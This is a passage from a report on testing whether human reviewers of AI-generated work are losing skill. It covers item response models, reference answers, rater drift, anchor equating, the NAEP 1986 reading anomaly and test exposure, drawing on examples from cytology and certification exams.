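Here b is the difficulty and a is the discrimination. Ability is usually scaled so that the average person is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The table below applies the formula to an engineer whose ability declines from one standard deviation above average to average. "Success" means finding and naming the fault. This is because the formula assumes that guesses never succeed, but a guess between approving and rejecting is right half the time.

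| Type of case | a | b | Success before | Success after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −2 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 2.6 points |
| Fairly hard | 1 | 0.5 | 70.1% | 29.9% | 40.1 points |
| Fairly hard, poor discrimination | 0.2 | 0.5 | 54.2% | 45.8% | 8.5 points |
| Extremely hard | 1 | 3 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 2.6 points |

On a test of 40 easy cases, the engineer would find about 40 faults before the decline and 39 after it, a difference that chance alone often produces. On 40 fairly hard cases that discriminate well between stronger and weaker reviewers, the number would fall from 28 to 12. A test that nearly everyone passes therefore cannot show decline until it is extreme, and a test that nearly everyone fails also shows decline poorly. The most informative cases are close in difficulty to the reviewers' present ability, and some easier ones help track people whose ability falls a long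 way.

An organisation with thirty reviewers cannot estimate a and b precisely, but it can compare how often its strongest and weakest thirds get each case right, preferably judging strength by something other than the same test. If the strong reviewers succeed 80% of the time and the weak ones 40%, the case is worth keeping. If the weak reviewers do better, the first thing to check is the answer key, since the strong reviewers may have seen something its author missed.

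### Where the right answers come from

The *reference answer* is the verdict that a test scores reviewers against. It can come from what happened later, from expert judgement, or from how someone constructed the test case.

Outcome evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For slides with a precancerous lesion or cancer, the US regulation requires a tissue biopsy to confirm the diagnosis. But outcomes can take years to appear, and a change that has caused no trouble may still have a fault that appears only under certain conditions. The case may also not give reviewers enough evidence to reach the true answer. Birdsong (2006), in *Comments on Gynecologic Cytology Proficiency Testing*, described high-grade slides that biopsies had confirmed and three experts had called good examples. For 18.3% of the slides that had not passed a further tryout, fewer than half of the people who examined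 the slide gave the exact diagnosis.

Most work has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm the right answer, so organisations rely on *adjudication*, in which several experts judge the case. The regulation requires three pathologists to agree on every slide, and for normal slides their agreement is the only safeguard. But Birdsong mentioned reports that test-takers had lost marks because slides with a reference answer of "normal" contained a few abnormal cells. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the experts know what answer to expect, as they did for one set of slides from the College of American Pathologists. Adjudicators of AI work should judge each case without seeing the AI system's own account, the checker's verdict or one another's opinions.

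Seeding gives the most certain answers for faulty cases because somebody put the fault there. Someone must still confirm that the alteration does harm and that the rest of the work is sound. Otherwise, a reviewer who flags a real fault that nobody knew about will be marked as raising a false alarm. Inserted faults can also look out of place, so reviewers may learn to spot the insertion rather than the fault. The largest weakness is that seeded cases test only the kinds of fault that someone thought to seed. Reviewers could score well on them for years while missing a new kind of error that the latest AI system makes. A bank of cases therefore needs a steady supply of naturally occurring faults, even if they are few and their answers less certain.

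### Field validation of Pap smear slides

The College of American Pathologists has faced these choices for decades. It mails slides to laboratories as an educational exercise, and in 2006 it added a graded test. A slide must pass *field validation*, a tryout on ordinary practitioners, before it can enter the graded test. According to Crothers and colleagues, at least 90% of the people who examine a slide must give its reference diagnosis, with a standard error no larger than 0.05, which generally requires 20 or more responses. Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, describe criteria with the same two figures but a broader definition of agreement. A response counted if it fell in the correct group out of three (unsatisfactory, normal or benign, and abnormal), although low-grade lesions also had to reach a set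 rate of exact agreement.

The limit on the standard error can exclude a slide even when agreement is high. If 18 of 20 people agree, agreement is 90% but the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 0.067, so the slide fails. It would pass if 19 of the 20 agreed, or if 36 of 40 did, which is still 90% agreement but lowers the standard error to 0.047.

Birdsong and colleagues argued that relying on expert agreement alone made tests unfair. They cited a workshop in which three slides had the same reference diagnosis, a low-grade lesion, but participants gave that answer 67%, 92% and 94% of the time. Two people could take tests with identical blueprints and have quite different chances of passing, which matters when the test decides whether someone may go on working.

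Renshaw, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring the significance of field validation in the College of American Pathologists*, reviewed more than 10,000 slides that three experts had approved for circulation. In the tryout, 19% of conventional smears and 15% of slides made with a newer liquid-based method failed. Failure rates varied widely by diagnosis. Only 4.5% of conventional slides showing squamous cell carcinoma failed, compared with 58% of those showing repair. Among liquid-based slides showing repair, 77% failed.

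Slide selection sharply reduced how often the graded test included repair and atrophic vaginitis (an inflammation of thinned vaginal tissue), the two benign conditions that readers most often mistook for high-grade lesions or cancer. In Crothers and colleagues' data, readers gave 7,987 answers on repair slides in the educational programme between 2000 and 2005, but only 1,082 in the test programme between 2006 and 2011, although the total number of answers rose by half. Answers on atrophic vaginitis fell from 982 to 5, while answers on yeast infections, which are easy to identify, tripled. The researchers attribute the near-disappearance of atrophic vaginitis to the difficulty of reaching 90% agreement, and acknowledge that only the best examples in each category reach the test.

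How many slides an agreement rule excludes depends on what counts as agreement. In *Atrophic Vaginitis* (Crothers, Booth and colleagues, 2012), between 90% and 97% of answers put the slides in the correct broad category, negative, depending on how the laboratory had prepared them, but only 54% to 66% named atrophic vaginitis itself. Most of the disagreement was between two benign labels, and the dangerous mistake, calling the slide high-grade or cancerous, made up about 3% of answers. A test that scored only the distinction between benign and dangerous could have kept many of these slides. Slides that more than 90% of participants recognised also tended to show more advanced changes than slides that fewer than 18% recognised, so requiring agreement selects textbook examples within a diagnosis as well as easy diagnoses.

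Field validation uses agreement as evidence both that the answer is right and that the case is fair to ask. A test meant to detect decline still needs right answers, but it can apply a looser standard of fairness. It can keep a case that only 60% of competent reviewers get right, provided that outcome evidence or seeding has established the answer and that strong reviewers do better on the case than weak ones. If strong and weak reviewers do equally badly, the case may be flawed.

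Repeating the tryout every year would make matters worse. As reviewers lost skill, more cases would drop below 90% and leave the test. Only cases that the weakened reviewers could still manage would remain, so the average score would stay above 90%. Birdsong and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and the removal of slides whose results deteriorate, because glass gets scratched and stains fade. This is sensible for a licensing test, but in a test of decline it could remove the evidence that reviewers are losing skill. An organisation should withdraw a case only after finding something wrong with the case itself, such as a sound code change that a library update has made faulty.

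Complaints can also lead test organisers to drop hard cases. The College reviews slides that participants challenge and sometimes removes them. Davey, Goodrich and colleagues report that appeals have fallen significantly and that participants regard the slides as fair. Reviewers of AI work should also be able to appeal, since some appeals will expose wrong answers, but organisers shouldn't drop a case just because an appeal shows that it is hard.

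### When adjudicators lose skill

Adjudicators usually come from the same profession as the reviewers and work with the same tools, so they may lose skill at the same time. Their agreement will not reveal this, because three experts who can no longer see a certain kind of fault will all judge the case sound, and a reviewer's correct report of the fault will be scored as a false alarm. If the adjudicators have come to rely on the checker, their answers will also shift towards its verdicts, which makes the checker look better and independent reviewers look worse.

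One protection is to test the adjudicators on old cases. The organisation keeps cases whose correct answers were confirmed by later events, along with the verdicts and reasoning of the panel that first judged them. It mixes some of these cases into each new batch without identifying them. If today's panel gets fewer right than the first panel did, its answers on new cases deserve less trust. The sample must include cases that the first panel got wrong, because a sample of only its successes would give it a perfect score and bias the comparison against later panels. Adjudicators can also work without the checker, and some can be recruited from outside the organisation among people who still do the work by hand, though the supply of such people may shrink too.

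### Work that no available expert can judge

Some AI work may be too difficult for anyone the organisation can find to judge. The organisation can give adjudicators advantages that reviewers lack, such as a week instead of an hour, permission to run the code, and colleagues to consult. If that isn't enough, outcomes may still settle the right answer. For example, the organisation can compare a forecast with what happened, or check a program mathematically without anyone having to follow its design.

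Seeding faults becomes harder when nobody can verify the original work. A partial solution is to show reviewers two versions of the same work, one with an added fault, and ask which is worse. That question has a right answer even if the original has flaws. But comparing two versions is easier than the real job, in which a reviewer sees one version and must decide whether to approve it.

Leaving out the work that experts cannot settle would make the test cover less and less of the job. Suppose adjudicators could settle 95% of a random sample of work five years ago and can settle 70% today. Reviewers' scores might have stayed steady, but they would now apply to a much smaller part of the job. The organisation should therefore report both the scores and the share of sampled work that adjudicators could settle.

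### Graders who become stricter or more lenient

If reviewers have to explain their verdicts, someone must grade the explanations, and the graders' standards can change too. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) defines *rater drift* as a change in how graders interpret and use established scoring criteria. If graders become stricter, a reviewer will appear to decline even if their explanations are as good as ever.

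Large school tests begin by fixing the scoring criteria. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes how this is done in an international test of mathematics and science. The test's designers try out new scoring guides on real pupils' answers, then add examples of answers that barely earn credit and answers that only seem correct. When a question returns in a later round, its guide must stay the same. Graders also need checking while they work. A common method, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, is to mix answers that experts have already scored into the graders' normal pile.

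Grading could still change gradually over several years. To detect this, testers store old answers and have current graders score them again. The answers are the same, so a systematic change in scores must come from the grading. NCES, the US government's education statistics centre, does this for the national school assessment. For questions worth two or three points, agreement between old and new scores should be within 8 percent of the agreement between two graders in the original round. For questions worth four to six points, the margin is 10 percent.

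The comparison can mislead if testers choose the old answers carelessly. Suppose graders pass half of all answers, and a second grader in the same year would reverse one in ten passes and one in ten failures. Three years later, a tester gives new graders 90 answers that originally passed and 10 that failed. If the new graders are exactly as strict as the old ones, they will fail 9 of the 90 and pass 1 of the 10, so the number of passes will fall from 90 to 82. The new graders will appear stricter only because the tester chose mostly answers that had passed.

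Donoghue and Sgammato show that the usual paired comparison goes wrong in this way. They instead take the old passes and the old failures separately, and compare the new verdicts on each group with those of second graders in the original year. In the example, second graders reversed 10% of passes then and new graders reverse 10% now, so nothing has changed. In their simulations, only this kind of analysis was effective. It requires a second grader for some answers in the first year, which an organisation can't arrange afterwards.

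Grading drift may be small in a well-run programme. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by the company's own staff on three years of a US school test. Grading was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter for short English answers. Essay grading became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on scales that spanned at least 432 points. An organisation with two graders is more vulnerable to drift, because one person's change of standards could affect half the scores.

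Software graders need the same check. A fixed rule gives the same answer the same score every year, but a language model may not after its developer updates it. Donoghue and Sgammato note that replacing a scoring program, even with an improved version, raises the same problem as changing human graders. If re-scoring shows a large shift in the scores on a question, testers may have to treat it as a different question in each of the two years or drop it from the later test.

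## Comparing scores from different test versions

Suppose the engineer belongs to a team of 30 reviewers. Last year the team took an unaided test on newly collected faulty changes, and found and named the fault in 66% of them. This year the team scores 66% again on a new set. The raw scores can't show whether the team kept its skill or lost some and faced easier cases.

Following the same blueprint every year reduces differences in difficulty between test versions but doesn't remove them. Measurement Research Associates' *How Much Does Test Difficulty Change Across Years?* (2008) compares four years of five certification exams, all built to the content guidelines of their fields. On a scale that put each exam's first-year difficulty at 5.00, one exam stayed between 4.96 and 5.02. Another rose to 5.42 by its fourth year, and another fell to 4.55 by its third. Without correction, the changes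 would have altered who passed in four of the five exams.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of US schoolchildren since 1969, had the same difficulty early on. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes how NAEP first published the percentage of pupils who answered each question correctly, and later added averages for groups of questions. After each round, NAEP released some questions to the public and replaced them with new ones, so each round's averages came from a different set of questions and were hard to compare with the next round's.

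### Putting people and cases on one scale

Testing organisations usually deal with this by estimating ability and difficulty separately. To do so they use an *item response model*, a formula for the chance that a particular person succeeds on a particular case. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

P is the chance of success, P / (1 − P) is the odds, and the logarithm is natural. The scale's unit is the *logit*. A reviewer whose ability equals a case's difficulty succeeds half the time. The success rate is 73% when ability is one logit above difficulty and 88% when it is two logits above.

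Logits are more useful than percentages for tracking change because the same loss of ability lowers a percentage by different amounts on easy and hard cases, as the earlier comparison showed.

The Rasch model assumes that all cases discriminate equally well between strong and weak reviewers. The formula used earlier to compare easy, hard and poorly discriminating cases comes from the two-parameter model, which gives each case its own discrimination as well as its own difficulty. That model usually describes real answers better, but it needs two estimates per case instead of one, and an organisation with 30 reviewers will struggle to make even one good estimate. *Examining the Construct Stability of the Family Medicine Certification Scale* (O'Neill, Stelter and Wang, 2024) explains another advantage of the Rasch model in an appendix. As long as people's answers fit the model, a question's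 estimated difficulty doesn't depend on the ability of the people who took it.

### Linking two years with anchor cases

Testers cannot compare two years using the model alone. If every reviewer lost one logit of ability and every case became one logit easier, the model would predict the same scores. Something has to stay the same between the two years, so testers usually repeat some of the cases. They call these repeated cases *anchors* and the adjustment based on them *equating*.

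Suppose last year's test contained 20 further cases besides the fresh ones, and the organisation mixes the same 20 into this year's test. The results are as follows, with log odds in brackets:

| | Last year | This year | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases (a different set each year) | 66% (0.66) | 66% (0.66) | 0 |
| Anchor cases (the same set) | 70% (0.85) | 62% (0.49) | −0.36 |

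The anchor cases haven't changed, so the fall of 0.36 logits is the estimated change in the team's ability. With that drop, the team should have scored about 58% on this year's fresh cases if they had been as hard as last year's. It scored 66%, so this year's fresh cases must have been easier, also by 0.36 logits. After equating, 66% on this year's fresh cases is equivalent to 58% on last year's, which is a decline even though the raw score looked stable.

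This calculation is approximate because it takes the log odds of an average percentage, as if the cases within each set were similarly difficult and the reviewers similarly able. If the anchors' difficulties had a standard deviation of one logit, the same percentages would imply a fall of slightly more than 0.4. Standard software avoids the approximation by estimating a difficulty for each case and an ability for each reviewer.

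The anchors also need to include sound cases, to show whether the team has only become less willing to flag anything. If its false-alarm rate on sound anchors had fallen from 20% to 14% over the same year, its d′ on the anchors would have barely changed.

### The error that more reviewers do not remove

An organisation could save trouble by skipping the anchors and assuming that two large random sets of cases are about equally hard. Suppose it draws 40 new cases a year from a stock whose difficulties have a standard deviation of one logit. The average difficulty of each year's cases has a standard error of 1/√40, or 0.16 logits, and the difference between two years' averages has a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/40), or 0.22 logits.

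At a success rate of 66%, 0.22 logits equals about five percentage points. About one year in twenty, the two versions would differ by more than 0.44 logits, or roughly ten points. A difference of that size would be enough to hide the decline in the example or to make one appear where none exists. Testing more people doesn't help, because they all take the same version, and if it is too hard or too easy, that affects all their scores.

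The next table gives the standard error of the estimated change in a team's ability, in logits. The first column of errors is for a team that takes 40 fresh cases each year, with no adjustment. The second is for a team that takes the same 20 anchors in both years, assuming the anchors stay equally hard.

| Reviewers | 40 fresh cases, unadjusted | 20 anchor cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
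| 30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Anchors halve the error with 30 reviewers but barely reduce it with eight. With 30 reviewers, a fall of 0.36 logits is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Without anchors, an organisation can still reduce the error by using more cases or by making the versions more alike. Using four times as many fresh cases would halve the error of 0.22. A blueprint would also halve it if it divided the stock of cases into types within which difficulty varied by only half a logit, and gave every version the same mix of types.

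### Choosing the anchors

Wolkowitz's *Unmasking Equating Challenges in Licensure and Certification* advises testers to consider the stability and statistical characteristics of anchor questions, and how well they represent the exam.

Anchors should be a small copy of the whole test, with the same mix of fault types, sound cases and levels of difficulty, because people can lose one skill and keep another. Suppose all 20 anchors contain encryption faults, and the team has become worse at encryption but no worse at payments. Analysts equating the two versions would mistake the fall on the anchors for a general loss of ability, and would conclude that this year's payment cases were easier than last year's when they were just as hard.

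The best anchors also have many earlier answers, according to O'Neill and colleagues, because an error in an anchor's estimated difficulty makes the comparison less accurate. Reviewers must not recognise the anchors from the previous test, which is difficult to ensure in a small team.

Finally, anchor questions go out of date. Haertel notes that NAEP's 1970 mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule, and that its reading objectives covered library card catalogues. NAEP's long-term series of science scores ended in 1999. Its governing board left science out of the next long-term test, in 2004, because the questions were seriously out of date and it was unclear how anyone could write comparable replacements. Software goes out of date faster than school science, so a reviewer who misses a fault in a framework that the company abandoned two years ago may have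 lost nothing that matters to the job.

### Noticing when an anchor has changed

Psychometricians call a change in a question's difficulty or discrimination over time *item parameter drift*. Testers look for it by comparing the anchor questions with one another. If the reviewers have become less able, all the anchors should look harder by a similar amount, and an anchor that has drifted should stand out from the rest.

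O'Neill and colleagues describe the usual statistic, *displacement*, which is the difference between the old difficulty assigned to an anchor and the difficulty calculated from this year's answers alone. If the displacement is very large, the tester stops using that anchor as a link and treats it as a new question with a new difficulty.

One bad anchor can greatly distort the estimated change in ability when a test is short. Suppose that the log odds of success on ten anchors fall by 0.36 on average. The fall is 0.2 for nine of them but 1.8 for the tenth, because a redesign of the code viewer now hides the line that contains the fault. Excluding the tenth anchor reduces the estimated loss of ability from 0.36 to 0.2 logits. When Kim, Gao and Kim (2017) linked old versions of a US licensing exam in *Robust IRT Scaling*, they dropped any common question whose estimates differed by more than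 twice the root-mean-square difference. In the example, the root mean square of the anchors' departures from the average is 0.48. The tenth anchor is 1.44 from the average, so this rule would exclude it.

A rule like this needs a lot of data. With 30 reviewers, the standard error of the change in a single anchor is about 0.55 logits, so an anchor can drift by one logit without being clearly distinguishable from sampling error.

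Applying the rule automatically may also throw out evidence of lost skill, just as withdrawing Pap smear slides whenever their results deteriorate may. The hidden line in the code viewer is a reason to drop the case. If the case and its presentation have not changed, the organisation should keep it and report the result for that kind of fault separately.

Comparing anchor items with one another also can't reveal a change that affects all of them equally. If all 20 became 0.36 logits harder because the test moved to a worse time of day, the results would look the same as if the reviewers had lost that much ability. Equating treats any shift shared by all the anchors as a change in the reviewers' ability, and only knowledge of the conditions in which they took the test can justify that.

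### Errors that build up over the years

An organisation that retires all its anchors after one reuse has to compare its first year with its tenth through a chain of nine links, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, so the total error after nine links is three times the error of one. For the team of 30, that is 3 × 0.12, or 0.36 logits, as large as the decline in the example. Errors in the same direction build up faster. If reviewers remembered a few anchors every year and so looked 0.05 logits better at each link, nine links would hide a loss of 0.45 logits.

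Keeping some first-year cases for occasional reuse allows a direct comparison between the first year and the tenth, without a chain of comparisons through the versions in between. But those cases have to stay secret and relevant for ten years.

Kim and colleagues show how much can depend on the way people build the links. They placed 45 sittings of the licensing exam, from 1992 to 2014, on one scale. Neighbouring sittings shared questions, and the scale started from the sitting of autumn 2014. One method estimated the difficulties for each sitting separately and joined the sittings to the scale one at a time, each through between 16 and 47 common questions. Another estimated the difficulties for many sittings together in a single run. The candidates' answers were the same, yet the two methods gave opposite accounts of the long-run trend:

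| | Failed, autumn 1992 | Failed, autumn 2014 | Average score, 1992 | Average score, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sitting at a time | 10.5% | 16.2% | 514 | 449 |
| Many sittings together | 24.4% | 16.7% | 425 | 449 |

The candidates of 2014 were weaker than those of 1992 according to the first method, but stronger according to the second. The methods differed most for the older sittings, which were far from the starting point of the scale. The exam's blueprint and question types changed in 2009, which may have contributed. Kim and colleagues also had to divide the older sittings into blocks because they could not run the joint estimation on all of them at once. They could not explain why the results diverged so much. Each sitting had roughly 900 to 2,200 candidates, far more than the number of reviewers in most organisations. An organisation that reports a ten-year trend should calculate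 it in more than one way and distrust any conclusion that depends on the method.

### What small teams can do

Small numbers of cases limit conclusions about individuals most. If each reviewer judges 60 cases a year, the estimated change in one reviewer's ability from year to year has a standard error of about 0.4 logits, even with perfect equating. A reviewer's ability would have to fall by about 0.8 logits, enough to drop from 66% to 47%, before the loss was clearly distinguishable from chance. The average for a team of eight is more informative, but the anchors in the earlier table still reduced its error only from 0.28 to 0.24.

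A small team can compare its scores more accurately with help from outsiders. Suppose 30 outside engineers judge last year's 40 fresh cases and this year's 40 in the same week. Their ability is the same for both sets, so the difference in their scores measures the difference in difficulty. The team of eight can use that figure to adjust its own scores, which would reduce the error to about 0.19 logits without showing anyone on the team the same case twice. This assumes that cases that are harder for the outsiders are also harder for the team, and it requires 30 people to judge 80 cases each. Several organisations with similar work could share the judging.

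If two groups have taken versions with no cases in common and nobody has taken both, statisticians can compare them using *covariates*, which are facts about the people tested. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) does this for a national school-leaving exam whose English tests share no questions. Pupils averaged 71.4 points out of 95 in spring 2017 and 49.1 that autumn. Much of that gap arises because many of the autumn pupils had failed or missed the exam in spring. The method therefore compares spring and autumn pupils who went to the same type of school, had similar scores on a compulsory test in their native language, and were either both on a first attempt or both on a repeat. It assumes that matched pupils from the two sittings would have the same distribution of scores if they took the same English test.

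The native-language test also comes in different versions, which can make the matching inaccurate. When Vařejková and colleagues simulated making this test ten points easier for one group, the equated scores were badly biased even with 50,000 pupils. They propose equating the native-language test first and using the corrected scores to match pupils. With 5,000 pupils, this changed the results by an average of 5.3 points when the two tests were strongly related and 2.1 points when they were less strongly related. It made little difference in the real exam, probably because the native-language tests had been about equally hard.

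Matching has a more basic flaw as a way to detect declining skill. An organisation would probably match its reviewers on years of experience, which assumes that people with ten years of experience are as good this year as those with ten years were last year. The method would attribute any fall in their scores to harder cases, so it could never detect that experienced reviewers had lost skill. Matching is more suitable for comparing two offices that took different versions in the same month, although Vařejková and colleagues only simulated groups of 5,000 or more and leave small samples to later research.

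### When the format of the test changes

Repeating a case word for word doesn't guarantee that it stays equally hard. The American Board of Family Medicine has certified US family doctors with a one-day exam that allows about 1.3 minutes per question and no reference material. In 2019 it gave doctors renewing their certification the option of answering up to 25 questions online each quarter instead. They had five minutes per question and could use books and the internet, but couldn't consult other people.

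O'Neill and colleagues compared the difficulty of 298 questions in the old format and in a new one that allowed extra time and resources, using answers from 11,497 doctors who took the new format. In the new format, 43% of the questions were easier, 20% were harder, and 37% showed no statistically significant change. The correlation between the old and new difficulties was 0.56, where 1 would mean the questions had kept their relative positions exactly. No single correction for the extra time and resources could therefore have made the two formats comparable.

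Two of the Board's doctors examined the questions whose difficulty had changed. For nearly all the questions that had become easier, a doctor could find or narrow down the answer within two or three minutes by typing key words from the question into a search engine. The questions that had become harder followed no single pattern, but most described complicated patients and would have needed several layers of searching, which is difficult to finish in five minutes. A Rasch model measures each question's difficulty relative to the others, so a question could also have registered as harder because open books helped doctors less with it than with most other questions.

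The 37% probably overstates how many questions were unaffected. Among questions that had already counted towards scores in the main part of the exam, only 20% showed no change. Their old difficulty had typically been estimated from 2,500 to 15,000 answers. Among questions that the Board had only tried out, typically on 160 to 960 people, 47% showed no change. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger samples, which make real changes easier to detect. The two formats also had different test-takers, and half of the study period fell during the pandemic, but later groups produced similar results.

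The Board treats a question that behaves differently in the new format as a new question and re-estimates its difficulty. This works only while enough questions remain stable to link the formats. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the new format also measures skill at looking things up quickly. An organisation that started letting its reviewers search documentation during the test would face both problems. Searching would help much more with faults that have a well-known name than with faults that a reviewer can find only by tracing the program's logic.

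### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP learned from its 1986 reading results how much small changes to a test can matter. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that scores fell steeply from 1984 to 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. The fall among 17-year-olds was equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

NAEP's staff doubted that reading ability had fallen so quickly. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that results in the other subjects looked normal, and that neither commercial test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline. The staff checked the sampling and the statistics, and considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which had happened on a day of testing, but none of this explained the drop. They postponed their report on reading trends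 because they didn't believe the figures.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that an expert panel appointed by the US Education Department attributed the fall in reading scores between 1984 and 1986 to changes in the test. Pupils had taken the 1986 version 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more questions about their background. The gap between strong and weak readers had widened, and the panel thought the changes might have affected weaker readers most. It also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high, because tougher graduation rules might have briefly driven more weak students out of school. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics.

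To settle the matter, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to pupils in 1988. Since the pupils came from the same year, differences between the two sets of results would show the effect of the test's design. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that the new analysis found only a slight decline between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, and a return to the 1984 level by 1988. This counts against Chall's explanation, because teaching methods are unlikely to have changed and changed back within four years. But the analysts described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its trend report.

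The analysts' best explanation was that NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Zwick (1992) also attributes the apparent drop partly to changes in the order and context of the questions. The questions had looked like good anchors because their wording had not changed. The analysts summed up the lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and advised NAEP to use new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

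A test can't stay the same forever. By 2004, many of the questions in NAEP's long-term test were more than 30 years old, and its staff wanted to replace some of them and to accommodate pupils with disabilities. They ran the old and new procedures in the same year. Haertel reports that the results differed by only a few points, and NAEP could continue its trend line on the same scale.

An organisation that wants to give its reviewers a new code viewer or a different time limit can run a smaller version of this *bridge study*. Each reviewer judges half of the 60 cases under the old conditions and the other half under the new ones, with the two sets of cases swapped for half of the team. This compares each reviewer with themselves, which cuts the standard error to about 0.1 logits. Giving half the team the old conditions and the other half the new ones would be too imprecise for a team of 30.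 If reviewers' abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, the two groups could easily differ by 0.4 logits by chance.

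## When reviewers have seen the cases before

Repeated cases can link one year's test to the next only if reviewers work them out afresh each time. A case's *exposure* is how often it has appeared in tests, which affects how likely reviewers are to recognise it or have heard about it. Suppose the engineer's success rate on unfamiliar cases falls from 70% to 60% over several years. Every case in the first test was new, so the engineer scored 70%. In the latest test, the engineer recognises 30% of the cases and gets 95% of those right, so the expected score is 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60%, or 70.5%, which looks like a tiny improvement.

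Using d′ instead of the share of correct verdicts doesn't correct for recognition. An engineer who recognises a sound case will avoid a false alarm on it, so recognition lowers the false-alarm rate as well as raising the hit rate, and both changes increase d′.

### How a case loses its value

Memory can distort a score even if the engineer never learned the right answers, because the engineer may repeat last year's verdict on any case that looks familiar. If that happens on 30% of cases, the success rate on those stays at last year's 70%, and a ten-point loss of ability shows up as a fall of only seven points. People do tend to repeat their answers. In *Reinstatement Candidate Credentialing Exam Performance* (Babcock and Siegel, 2022), people who retook a medical imaging exam and got the same question wrong twice chose the same wrong option 67.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected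 from guessing among three wrong options.

Seeing a question before raises scores more when people have also been given the answer. The Charité medical school in Berlin kept its exam questions secret until 2017, then began letting students take their papers home and publishing the answers online. Appelhaus, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Feedback, fairness, and validity*, analysed 10,148 uses of questions over the next two years. When a published question was reused, the share of correct answers was on average 11 percentage points higher than on its first use. When an unpublished question was reused, the share was on average one point lower. The school had roughly 2,000 questions to draw on for each exam, and Appelhaus and colleagues suspect the effect would be larger with a smaller bank.

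In a small team, colleagues can spoil a test case by discussing it over lunch. A trainer who knows the test may unintentionally leak it by spending the next month on the faults it contains. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bars managers who have signed the security agreement for a reactor operator licensing exam from giving candidates technical guidance or training that could compromise the exam.

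Some of the improvement after feedback is real, however. If the engineer missed a change that lacked a permission check, and now looks for permission checks in all code, the engineer has become a better reviewer. Merely remembering that the invoice change was the bad one raises the score without improving the engineer's reviewing. Testing with new cases that have the same kind of fault can distinguish the two, because remembering the old answers doesn't help with them. Scores on the new cases may still rise because the engineer is familiar with the test itself and knows, for example, how to pace the work. An unscored practice round before the first test removes some of that advantage.

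### AI tools as a source of answers

Nearly 90,000 doctors take an online assessment from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) outside test centres. According to McDonald's *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* (2026), the board prohibits taking screenshots and importing the full text of a question into an AI tool. The board looks for statistical signs that someone knew questions in advance. It has suspended a small number of participants and requires a still smaller number to take a supervised exam instead. The board also discards leaked questions, which other doctors then have to replace, according to ABIM's *To Share or Not to Share* (2025).

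A reviewer who pastes a case into an AI tool may leave a copy that other people or later models can use. The tool can also supply an answer, even if it has never encountered the case. New cases therefore keep reviewers from remembering the answers or hearing them from others, but do not keep them from consulting a capable AI model during the test. An unaided test needs a computer without access to such a model, or a supervisor in the room. The organisation also has to keep its case bank out of any data used to train the checker. Otherwise the checker will score too high on those cases, and its contribution to assisted performance will appear larger than it is.

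Secrecy may also protect a bank less than it used to. In *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025) had three AI models write family medicine questions from public descriptions of doctors' work. One of the models also wrote questions using the certifying board's confidential guidelines and sample questions. They compared the two sets on a similarity score where 0.65 counts as high and 0.90 as a near-duplicate. Average similarity was 0.56 or 0.70, depending on the software used. For questions on hypertension, a narrow subject, the averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.87.

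These figures suggest that a narrow, published list of fault types makes a test easier to predict. They don't show that anyone could reproduce a real exam, because two questions about blood pressure can be similar without having the same answer. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping practice questions strictly separate from test questions. They also point out that producing thousands of good practice questions may be more like intensive study than theft.

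### Measuring exposure

A case's *exposure rate* is the share of tests in which it appears. If an organisation draws 20 cases at random from a bank of 200 for each test, every case has an exposure rate of 10%. Any two tests share only two cases on average, but familiar cases accumulate. A reviewer who has taken four such tests has seen about 34% of the bank, so roughly seven of the 20 cases in the fifth test will be familiar. After 12 tests, the reviewer has seen about 72% of the bank (1 − 0.9¹²).

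Uneven use makes this worse. The *test overlap rate*, as *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (2017) defines it, is the average proportion of cases that two people's tests have in common. For a bank of N cases and tests of J cases, it is

overlap = J/N + (N/J) × S²

where S² is the variance of the exposure rates. If all 200 cases are equally popular, S² is zero and the overlap is 10%. Now suppose that 40 favourite cases each appear in 40% of tests and the other 160 each appear in 2.5%. A test still has 20 cases, but the overlap is 32.5%, so two tests share 6.5 cases instead of two.

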